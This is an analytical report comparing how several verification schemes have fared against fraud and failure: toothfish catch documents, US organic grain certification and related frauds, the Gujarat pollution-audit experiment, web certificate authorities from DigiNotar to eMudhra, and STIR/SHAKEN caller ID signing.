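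The table allows a rough test of the documents' effect, because import checks should hurt poachers wherever they fish, while patrols matter mainly where the ships go. Between 2001/02 and 2003/04, illegal catches fell by 89% around Kerguelen and the Heard and McDonald Islands, which France and Australia patrolled, but by only 46% elsewhere. That suggests patrols or local depletion caused much of the decline. The comparison may understate the effect of the documents, though, because some poachers probably moved out of the patrolled waters. Later in the decade, most illegal fishing took place on remote banks and closer to Antarctica.

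The blacklist and the documents also reinforced each other. Members must not license a blacklisted vessel and generally deny it entry to their ports, which lowers its resale value. Catch documents help officials recognise such a vessel because they record its permanent registration number as well as its name, which is easy to change.

Österblom and Bodin credit the fall of about 90% in illegal fishing to joint enforcement by 117 organisations, including governments, campaign groups and licensed fishing companies. Their survey of who worked with whom can't show how much each measure contributed, but they doubt that falling demand was the cause. FAO notes that CCAMLR never intended the catch documents to work alone. The documents probably contributed little to the fall in the late 1990s but substantially to the later one.

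### What still got through

Traders could evade the scheme by mislabelling the fish. Lack cites a 2004 analysis by the National Environment Trust, an American campaign group, which found that traders commonly labelled toothfish as sea bass, a name that attracted less attention from customs. In Cape Town, fisheries inspectors had limited ability to identify the species.

A captain could also falsely claim to have caught toothfish outside CCAMLR's waters, since some live off South America, for instance. This is easier if the flag state cooperates. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean*, Uruguay and Russia, both members of CCAMLR, validated documents for illegal catches.

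Other fish went to places that did not take part. In 2007 CCAMLR acknowledged that Hong Kong and Indonesia had not implemented the scheme, that Singapore had done so only in part, and that ports in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia were receiving blacklisted vessels. Non-participants faced no formal penalty. The parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, had passed a resolution that recommended the scheme but did not require it. Markus Burgener of TRAFFIC told Makoni, a reporter for World Fishing & Aquaculture, that there was therefore "no real leverage" over non-participants through either CCAMLR or CITES.

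The early documents were paper forms, often with missing or incorrect entries, and officials sometimes had to work from illegible faxes. CCAMLR tested an online system in the early 2000s, and by 2013 its rules defined a catch document as an electronic one. Officials now create and validate every document in a central database, which makes it much harder to forge one or reuse a genuine one. But the database doesn't show whether the flag state checked the satellite track.

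CCAMLR stopped publishing estimates of the illegal catch in 2011 because of doubts about the method, and some illegal fishing probably still goes undetected (Dunstan et al., 2020). The main figure now comes from licensed operators, whose Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO) estimates in its *IUU History* that the illegal catch has been under 250 tonnes a year since 2016.

### Why toothfish were easier to control

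There were few illegal vessels to find, and CCAMLR based its whole 2009/10 estimate of illegal fishing on sightings of seven named vessels. Illegal catch was also hard to land unnoticed. Fishing fleets freeze most toothfish on board and send them to distant markets, so a large cargo usually has to pass through a port, where an official can inspect it, and then through customs in one of a few importing countries. Rough diamonds are easier to smuggle because a person can carry a very valuable quantity across a land border in a pocket.

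The high price of toothfish also helped, because it made patrols and inspections worth paying for and gave licensed companies a reason to expose poachers, whose catches led CCAMLR to cut legal quotas. In 1997 these companies helped fund a group that tracked illegal vessels and passed the information to governments. According to FAO, documented fish sold for much more than undocumented fish in Japan and the United States, so honest sellers also wanted the documents.

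A high price also rewards poachers. Toothfish sold for about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s and for about $30 according to a more recent CCAMLR account. At $30, even 250 tonnes of illegal fish a year would be worth $7.5 million to anyone who could still find a buyer.

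## Organic grain and auditors paid by those they audit

Officials from several governments sign each toothfish document, whereas the verifiers of organic grain in the United States are mostly private companies called certifiers. Each farm or trader chooses the certifier that inspects it and pays the certifier's fee. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor.

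### How a farm gets certified

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets national organic standards under a 1990 law. The standards forbid genetically modified seed and most synthetic pesticides, and converting an ordinary field can take three years. USDA's National Organic Program accredits certifiers, and farms and grain traders hire a certifier of their choice. The certifier reviews the client's plans and records and normally sends an inspector once a year. Peter Whoriskey's 2017 investigation for The Washington Post (available in full as The Bullvine's *The labels said ‘organic.’*) found that certifiers announced most inspections days or weeks ahead. Certifiers had to test samples from only 5% of their clients for pesticides.

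An organic certificate shows that a certifier approved a farm's methods, or a trader's way of keeping organic grain separate, but it doesn't identify any particular shipment. At the time of the frauds described below, an importer had to check that its supplier held a certificate and keep the receipts, but did not have to trace the grain back to a farm. The label roughly doubled the price. DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017) put ordinary soybeans at $8.68 a bushel and organic ones at $17 to $18.

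### Randy Constant's fields

Randy Constant, a farmer from Chillicothe, Missouri, owned a company with genuine USDA certificates to grow organic corn and soybeans in Missouri and Nebraska, according to Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*. He also owned an Iowa brokerage that sold the grain. From 2010 to 2017 he told customers that their grain came from his certified fields, but he had bought some of it from other growers, sprayed some of the certified fields with forbidden chemicals, and mixed organic grain with non-organic grain.

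*Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019) reports that Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, roughly 300,000 tonnes, and that over 90% of it was falsely labelled. He made at least $142 million in sales. His 2016 sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States that year. Most of the grain was fed to chickens and cattle, so thousands of shoppers paid extra for meat wrongly sold as organic. In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received sentences of 3 to 24 months.

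The certificates covered Constant's farms, so he could sell any load under them. An inspector could have compared the bushels sold with what the certified acres could plausibly produce, but only with honest records. An associate later pleaded guilty to falsely signing documents related to the scheme (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*).

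Customers seem to have noticed the problem first. According to USDA Office of Inspector General's *Defendant Sentenced to 22 Months in Prison* (2021), a grain broker's customers tested the organic corn and soybeans they had bought and found signs of genetic modification. The National Organic Program received several such complaints between 2007 and 2014. The broker was probably Constant, since the notice concerns a farmer whom the same federal court sentenced two months after Constant. If so, USDA had warnings years before the sales stopped.

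### Soybeans through Turkey

In late 2016 the ship Four Diamond brought 16,250 tonnes of soybeans to Stockton, California. USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017) traces them to Ukraine. Between March and October 2016, the Dubai company Hakan Organics had imported four lots of ordinary soybeans from Ukraine into Turkey. Somebody had fumigated the beans in Ukraine with aluminium phosphide, which the organic rules prohibit. Ukrainian officials recorded the treatment on plant-health certificates, and Turkish officials cited those certificates when the four lots became one cargo.

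On 12 November a certified Turkish trader, Beyaz Agro, asked its certifier, Kiwa-BCS, for transaction certificates. Unlike ordinary organic certificates, these cover a particular shipment. Beyaz Agro left out the Ukrainian papers and attached two certificates from another accredited certifier for 26,244 tonnes of organic soybeans from Russia. Its shipping documents described the cargo as organic, but the importer's copies described it as "non-GMO soybeans". Kiwa-BCS issued three genuine certificates three days later. The price rose from about $360 a ton to almost $600, adding some $4 million to the cargo's value.

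The fraud was exposed by plant-health certificates, which recorded origin and fumigation for another purpose and were written by officials with no stake in the organic price. After USDA confirmed the certificates with both governments, Beyaz Agro admitted in May 2017 that it had shipped Ukrainian beans in place of Russian ones, and USDA revoked its certification. Hakan Organics blamed Beyaz Agro. USDA's *Administrator's Decision* rejected Hakan's appeal that July, partly because the two companies had shared a trade-fair booth where staff handed out cards naming the same man as an officer of both.

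Whoriskey also examined two cargoes of supposedly organic corn, each of about 21,000 tonnes, that came from uncertified Romanian companies. Perdue Agribusiness refused one because it could not confirm the paperwork, and DFI Organics turned down part of the other because the broker could not resolve DFI's doubts. The sellers went on offering the corn to other buyers.

There had been plenty of warning. Between 2014 and 2016, imports of organic corn from Turkey rose from 15,000 tonnes to 399,000, far faster than farmers could normally have converted land to organic farming. John Bobbe, who ran a cooperative of American organic farmers, gave USDA the names of suspicious ships in September 2016. He told Modern Farmer (*Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap*, 2018) that officials said it was too late to investigate. An industry insider later passed shipping records to Whoriskey. USDA investigators visited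 the soybean importer in March 2017 and proposed revoking the sellers' certificates in April, two weeks before the Post published. By the time officials took samples from the Stockton warehouse, buyers had already received well over half of the beans.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements* found that USDA had no system for verifying organic documents at the seven US ports auditors visited in 2017, so customs officers could not help check them. Import certificates were required only for goods from certain countries whose organic standards the United States recognised as equivalent.

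Prosecutors charged Hakan Organics, its parent company and three people in an indictment unsealed in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Multinational Corporation and Several Individuals Charged with Multimillion-Dollar Organic Grain Fraud Scheme* lists five cargoes, and the four with stated values total about $25 million. The charges are allegations, and the department's case page, last updated in April 2024, showed no outcome.

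### The Gujarat audit experiment

In both frauds, certifiers approved sellers who were paying them, and other people found the problem. That doesn't prove the payments made the certifiers less careful. The best test of that link is the Gujarat experiment by Duflo and colleagues, which gave half the factories randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, although those auditors were checking pollution.

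The factories were small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile works, and auditors had to visit each one three times a year. Factories that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

In the reformed half, auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit, and engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of their readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured readings at factories outside the reformed half, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare false reporting under the two systems.

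| Measure | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that re-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of factories as meeting the limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors probably favoured figures just under the limit because they let a factory pass without attracting attention. The reform reduced this habit but did not end it.

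Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the reformed factories, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped on its own. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, though the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

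About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group also inflate the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap extreme readings.

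Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, Gujarat approved in 2012 random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks for its own audit scheme, and introduced them in January 2015.

### How far the result carries over to grain

Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has this conflict of interest, and in every one they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. Companies that issue website certificates also depend on fees from the sites they certify. The experiment therefore gives good reason to suspect organic certifiers of leniency, but it can't show how lenient they are.

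Organic status is also harder to re-check than smoke. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later, but organic status depends on how somebody grew and handled a crop, which may leave no trace in the grain. Whoriskey obtained the results of pesticide tests on certified farms in China. Ceres, a German certifier, found more than trace amounts of pesticide in 37% of 232 samples. The French certifier Ecocert reported residue in about 1% of 360 samples in 2015 and in 8% the following year, after slightly changing its criteria. The gap doesn't prove that Ecocert was lenient, because the two had different clients and methods, and Ceres mostly tested leaves, which are more likely to show pesticide use. But a farm hiding pesticide use would still have reason to avoid Ceres.

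The Gujarat auditors invented readings, whereas Beyaz Agro deceived its certifier. Miles McEvoy, who ran the National Organic Program at the time, told the certifier Oregon Tilth that the certifiers in the Hakan case "followed all procedures and checked all documents". Paying Kiwa-BCS from a central fund would not have given it the missing Ukrainian papers. Public inspectors can miss fraud too. An Iowa farmer who pleaded guilty in 2023 had hidden his use of forbidden treated seed from a state agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*.

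So independence would mainly help against certifiers who knowingly approve bad clients. For those who don't look hard, re-checks and accuracy bonuses seem more promising, because they give a certifier a reason to ask for one more document. Kiwa-BCS had little to gain from asking for more paperwork, whereas Perdue, which had its own business to protect, asked for it and refused a cargo from Hakan Organics.

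### Reputation and accreditation

Defenders of the system can reply that certifiers depend on their reputations and that USDA can withdraw their accreditation. Honest farmers have a reason to prefer strict certifiers, because fraud lowers the price of their crops. Organic grain prices fell by more than 25% as imports grew.

Reputation has some effect. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors in Gujarat did good work and appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that these auditors used their reputations to shield selected factories from scrutiny. This may have kept good auditors in business, but neither it nor the regulator's power to revoke auditors' licences cleaned up the market.

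The incentive is probably weaker for organic grain. Shoppers look for the USDA seal, which is the same for every certifier, and egg buyers can't tell who certified the hens' feed, so one certifier's carelessness damages the label they all use. The penalties that USDA and prosecutors announced in the Constant and Hakan cases fell on sellers, and Kiwa-BCS received a copy of the letter revoking its client's certification. It would have been hard to justify withdrawing accreditation from a certifier that had followed every procedure. Accreditation mainly disciplines certifiers that skip steps and does little to reward those that find fraud.

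### The 2024 enforcement rule

In 2018 Congress told USDA to change how it enforced the organic standards. The resulting Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule took legal effect in March 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards*. USDA began implementing it on 19 March 2024.

Every organic shipment entering the country now needs an electronic import certificate, which a certifier issues and the importer files with customs. Many brokers and traders who used to be exempt must get certified. Businesses must keep records that trace products back through the supply chain, and inspectors must check that a client has not sold more organic goods than it grew or bought. Certifiers must inspect at least 5% of their clients each year without notice.

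Checking quantities is the obvious way to catch a seller like Constant, if the inspector can see all the sales. The import certificates alone would not have stopped the Four Diamond, because a certifier who believed Beyaz Agro's papers would have issued one. But USDA can add up the certificates and notice when a country suddenly exports 25 times as much organic corn.

Under the rule, farms still choose and pay their certifiers, although a federal cost-share programme refunds part of the fee. The National Organic Coalition complained in *Organic Advocates Make Their Voices Heard* (April 2026) that USDA had not released the cost-share money for 2025 or 2026.

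The evidence on the rule's effects is recent and comes mostly from USDA. USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) presents import data for 2025, the first full calendar year under the rule, and gives an example of how officials used it to keep fraudulent products out. According to a later issue, USDA staff now search the certificates for suspicious shipments and sample grain at ports, including Baltimore, where some of the Hakan cargoes landed. They also take action against certifiers that fail to detect fraud.

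Organic groups agree that import checks have increased but worry about who will carry them out. In The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Washington Developments Affecting Organic Agriculture* (2026), Abby Youngblood of the National Organic Coalition credits the rule with increasing oversight of imports. In the same article, Chapman, another industry representative, estimates that about a third of USDA's staff have left, which has slowed decisions.

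A rise in blocked shipments could mean that USDA is catching a larger share of fraud or that fraud is increasing. To tell which, USDA could adopt the re-checks used in Gujarat. Each year, investigators hired by neither the seller nor the certifier would trace a random sample of organic cargoes back to the field.

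## Website certificates and the power of browsers

Website owners, like organic farmers, choose and usually pay the organisations that certify them. The penalties in the organic grain frauds fell on the sellers, but on the web they fall on the certifiers, because browser makers can make a certifier's work worthless by removing it from their list of trusted certifiers. They have driven several companies out of the certificate business this way, most recently in the autumn of 2026.

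### What a browser checks

Data sent between a browser and a website passes through equipment that other people run, such as a café's wifi router or a national phone network. Any of those people could pose as the website and read the visitor's password, but certificates let the browser detect the impostor.

1. The site sends the browser its certificate, a small file containing the site's domain name, an expiry date and a public key.
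2. The browser checks the signature on the certificate, which comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a domain. Most authorities sign with an intermediate key and keep a more important root key locked away, so the browser follows a short chain of signatures up to the root.
3. The browser looks for that root on its trust list. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each maintain one. If the root isn't there, the visitor sees a full-page warning instead of the site.
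4. The site proves that it holds the secret key matching the public key in the certificate. An impostor can copy the certificate, but not the secret key. Browser and site then encrypt everything they exchange.

The C2PA, which writes the Content Credentials standard, has borrowed the idea of a trust list.

The authority's own check is usually automatic. It gives the applicant a random code and then looks for that code on the site or in the domain's public settings, where only someone who controls the domain could have put it.

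Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, which is a built-in flaw of the system. A bank can pay a careful authority, but browsers will accept a certificate for the bank's domain from all the others too, so its customers' safety depends on the least careful authority. Since 2017 authorities have had to check whether a domain's owner has published a record naming the authorities it permits. This prevents honest mistakes but doesn't stop a hacker who controls an authority's signing system.

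The payments don't encourage care either, and authorities hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included notaries and the Dutch government. In *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the breach, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) trace an intruder who got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. They identified 531 false certificates and thought there could be more. According to SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, the most critical servers had weak passwords and no anti-virus software.

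One false certificate covered all of Google's subdomains, including Gmail's, and for weeks somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. The attackers probably corrupted the address records that tell computers where to find a site, so that people looking for Google reached the attackers' machine instead. Most browsers accepted the false certificate because DigiNotar was on their lists of trusted issuers. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses affected by the attack, 95% of them Iranian. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several can share an address.

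DigiNotar had known about the break-in since 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with office records. They revoked the false certificates they found and thought they had contained the problem, but they missed the one for Google. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Google had built an extra check into Chrome for its own sites, so Chrome rejected the certificate even though it met the ordinary requirements. If the attackers had impersonated a bank, the spying could have gone on much longer.

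DigiNotar couldn't save itself by cancelling the false certificates, because the intruder had taken over all eight issuing servers, which also held most of the logs, and had tampered with the records. False certificates might even have looked identical to genuine ones. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

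### Public logs of certificates

Nobody outside DigiNotar could see which certificates it had issued. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to fix this by requiring certificates to appear in public logs.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a version of it to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry, and the authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox now reject certificates without them. Log operators can't quietly delete an entry, because they publish a single hash of all the entries, which outsiders can save and compare with later hashes.

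Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) describes finding one for google.com that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued on 14 September 2015. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, said it came from internal testing. Symantec's first investigation found 23 test certificates for domains belonging to Google and others, and Google soon found more, according to Slashdot's *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation*.

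The logs only help if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority on Microsoft's list, issued twelve certificates for the address of a popular service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without its permission. The certificates were in the logs all along, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had failed.

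### How browser makers drop an authority

A sudden removal breaks the websites of the authority's honest customers, so browser makers usually give them time to switch.

| Authority | Removal announced | Browsers reject new certificates | Browsers reject existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (Netherlands) | by 3 September 2011 | at once | at once |
| Symantec (United States) | September 2017 | issued after 1 December 2017 | April and October 2018 |
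| Entrust (United States) | June 2024 | issued after 11 November 2024 | no, they run until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | May 2025 | issued after 31 July 2025 | no, they run until expiry |
| eMudhra (India), eight faulty keys | October 2026 | at once | at once |
| eMudhra, remaining root | November 2026 | logged after 16 November 2026 | no, they run until expiry |

The dates for Symantec and later cases are Chrome's.

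Symantec came under scrutiny again in January 2017, when a post on a public forum pointed out some questionable certificates. Fordham's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017) quotes Google's complaint that the initial count of 127 had grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called Google's account exaggerated. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives a more serious reason for distrusting the company: Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations' security was deficient.

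Google's first plan was to begin phasing out Symantec's certificates in August 2017, but so many sites used them that Google kept accepting the first large group until April 2018. Symantec could have rebuilt its systems under supervision, but it sold its certificate business to another certificate authority, DigiCert.

Google dropped Entrust although the company had suffered no known break-in. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google blamed six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, it judged Entrust's latest commitments too similar to earlier ones that had failed. Entrust's Todd Wilkinson, in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), called the decision disappointing but said the company understood what had led to it. Entrust sold its public certificate business to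 Sectigo, a competitor, in January 2025. Google gave a similar reason for dropping Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, citing "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" (quoted in Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*).

The logs made these gentler removals possible. Chrome now dates a certificate by its log timestamp, so an authority it has dropped can't evade the deadline by backdating new certificates.

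eMudhra's failure was more basic. A secret key of the type it used should be a random number with 384 binary digits. The public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result when the number is huge. But the eight secret keys that eMudhra generated in April 2025 were all below 256, and one was simply 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight from the public certificates on a laptop in less than a second, by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anyone who did the same could have issued certificates for any website.

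A researcher reported the compromised keys to the browser makers on 17 October 2026. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla blocked the certificates in Firefox within three hours. Removing eMudhra's root did not protect every program, because Sectigo had also signed the eight certificates with its own root.

The logs contained no website certificates issued with these keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) concludes that nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require logging. That is a big improvement on 2011, when investigators couldn't list the false certificates. But Helme points out that most other software that connects to websites, including many tools that install programs, checks neither the logs nor whether an authority has cancelled a certificate. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against that software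 in the eighteen months before the report.

Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that Google also cut off eMudhra's other root because the company had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled its keys. By then eMudhra had decided to leave the certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). The threat of removal is a weak deterrent to a company with so little to lose, whereas removal put DigiNotar out of business.

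### How nearly every site came to have a certificate

In 2015 most web pages still travelled unencrypted. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install them and remember to renew them. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority funded by sponsors and donors, opened to the public that December. It issues free certificates, and software on the site's own server requests, installs and renews them.

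| Date | Share of pages that Firefox loaded over encrypted connections |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | about 39% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

Google's figures for Chrome are higher. They rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to between 95% and 99% around 2020, and have changed little since. Both companies count page loads, so popular sites carry more weight.

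Browser makers also began to penalise sites without a certificate. In January 2017 Chrome started showing "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to every unencrypted page. In October 2025 Google announced that a year later Chrome would start asking users for permission before first opening any public site without encryption.

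It mattered that free certificates came before Google put a warning on every unencrypted page. If Google had done this in 2015, people would have seen the warning on most of the web and probably learned to ignore it, and site owners would have had to pay for a certificate to remove it. When it did so in 2018, fewer pages were unencrypted and certificates were free. Nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from that of the free certificates, and other changes also helped, such as hosting companies adding encryption for all their customers.

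This comes close to the unraveling that Dranove and Jin describe, because the browser detects a missing certificate for the visitor and honest sites have almost no reason to go without one.

### Honest certificates on dishonest sites

A certificate shows that a site controls its domain name, but not who the owner is or whether they are honest. Someone who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it without any authority breaking a rule. The record is accurate, so this isn't laundering, but it leaves out what the visitor most wants to know.

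Fraudsters took up certificates as quickly as everybody else. PhishLabs, a security company, found that about a quarter of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) used encryption in the autumn of 2017, 49% a year later and 84% by the end of 2020. Fraudsters needed certificates because Chrome would otherwise have put a warning on their pages.

For years browsers showed a padlock next to the address of an encrypted site, and many people thought it meant the site was safe. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood the icon correctly. Chrome replaced it with a neutral symbol in 2023.

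Authorities also sold a more expensive kind of certificate, for which they checked the owner's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the address. In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payments company, and obtained one of these certificates for it, in which every fact was true. Chrome and Firefox made the names less prominent in 2019, when research suggested that users paid them little attention.

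### Who controls the lists

Certificate authorities cannot veto decisions against them, as any government in the Kimberley Process can. *Entrust situation*, a set of slides by Rowley and Trzupek from Entrust's competitor DigiCert, puts Chrome's market share at about 65% in 2024. An authority that Chrome stopped trusting could not sell website certificates, because about two-thirds of visitors' browsers would reject them.

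Browser makers can also set rules that authorities oppose. In 2019 every browser maker that voted in a joint industry body supported cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months, but the authorities rejected the proposal. Apple then announced that Safari would refuse longer-lived certificates from September 2020, and the limit became the industry's standard. More recently, Google decided to allow each authority only two roots for website certificates in Chrome from September 2027, and DigiCert is moving its customers to new roots to comply.

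Google also has a conflict of interest, because it runs its own certificate authority while deciding whether its competitors stay in business. The system has no independent body to hear appeals. In its defence, Google publishes its reasons, and outsiders can read the incident reports and question authorities on public forums. The faults at Symantec, Entrust and eMudhra were well documented, and Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft make their own decisions. Still, a small site owner whose authority is dropped has to find another one without having had a say.

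In 2021, the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to accept website certificates from authorities approved by EU member states, and to display the verified identity of each site's owner. Supporters wanted people to know who they were dealing with, and objected to a few mostly American companies deciding which European authorities could operate.

Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the plan in 2023. They warned that because any authority can sign for any domain, one government could use an approved authority to intercept traffic across the EU, and browser makers would not be free to remove that authority. Kazakhstan had tried something similar in 2019, when it told its citizens to install a government root that allowed it to read their encrypted traffic. Browser makers blocked that root.

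The EU's 2024 regulation is a compromise. Browsers must recognise the approved certificates and display the owner's identity, but the preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections and check domains. They can also take precautions against a certificate if they have well-founded security concerns and notify the authorities. This should let them keep their own lists for encryption and use the state-approved certificate only to show a name, though Carroll's Stripe, Inc suggests the name will be of limited use.

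The DigiNotar case gives the researchers some support. A Dutch regulator had registered the company as an approved provider of legally binding electronic signatures. It ended that registration on 14 September 2011, eleven days after most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar.

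## Caller ID signing in the United States

American phone companies have adapted the web's certificates and signatures to stop spoofing, which means making a false number appear on the recipient's phone. Some spoofing is legitimate, as when a company shows its main number for calls that staff make from other lines. But a fraudster can also show a bank's number and pose as the bank. Robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, let fraudsters try this on huge numbers of people at little cost. In early 2025 Americans received about 14 robocalls each a month, legal and illegal, according to figures cited in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025).

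In 2019 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, to make them sign calls on internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with extensions for some. Under the system they use, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's own phone company both checks the caller and signs the call, whereas an outside authority checks websites.

### How a signed call travels

Suppose a dentist calls a patient who uses a different carrier (phone company).

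1. The dentist's carrier, known as the originating carrier, decides how far it can vouch for the number that the patient will see. It adds the number, its own name and a grade called an attestation level to the message that sets up the call. It then signs this information with its secret key and includes a link to its certificate.
2. Intermediate carriers pass the message along. There may be several, because carriers often choose the cheapest route.
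3. The patient's carrier follows the link and checks the signature. If anyone changed the number on the way, the check fails.
4. The patient's carrier decides how to treat the call. Carriers commonly feed the level into software that blocks some calls and labels others as likely spam, and they may also show the customer that the number is verified.

| Level | What the signing carrier claims |
|---|---|
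| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, knows who its customer is, and has verified that the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and knows who its customer is, but has not verified the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

If the dentist got the number from the same carrier, the call qualifies for an A. If the number came from another company, the carrier normally gives the call a B unless it has another way to verify the dentist's right to use the number. Under the technical standard, each carrier decides what counts as verification.

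Even a correct A doesn't mean the caller is honest. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, points out that callers can rent numbers for temporary use. A fraudster who does this isn't spoofing, so the carrier can correctly give the call an A.

### Where signatures disappear

Part of the phone network still runs on older switching equipment, whose call setup messages cannot carry the signature. A call that crosses an older network at any point loses its signature, much as a picture often loses its metadata when somebody uploads it to a social platform. A later carrier may sign the call again, but it doesn't know the caller and can only give a C. The dentist's call, first signed with an A, then has a C, and another old network further along would remove that too.

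Smaller carriers have been slower to replace this equipment, partly because of the cost. TNS, which analyses calls for phone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the seven largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers (TNS, 2026). The largest carriers had already reached 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024). In the first half of 2026, the two figures were about 85% and 20% (TNS, 2026).

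TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software, counts signed calls as they arrive at the hundreds of carriers that use its products. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls were signed on arrival, the highest share the company has seen.

| Level, August 2026 | Share of all arriving calls | Robocalls as a share of calls at this level |
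|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to only 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus doesn't explain the remaining 7.3 points. TransNexus and TNS also profit when carriers worry about unsigned calls. A month before publishing its 2025 figures, TNS launched a service that moves smaller carriers off old equipment.

The signed share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and TransNexus told the FCC that calls crossing older networks were at least partly to blame. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups alleged that scammers deliberately choose these routes to remove signatures that might get their calls blocked. Calls may also cross an old network because it is on the cheapest route.

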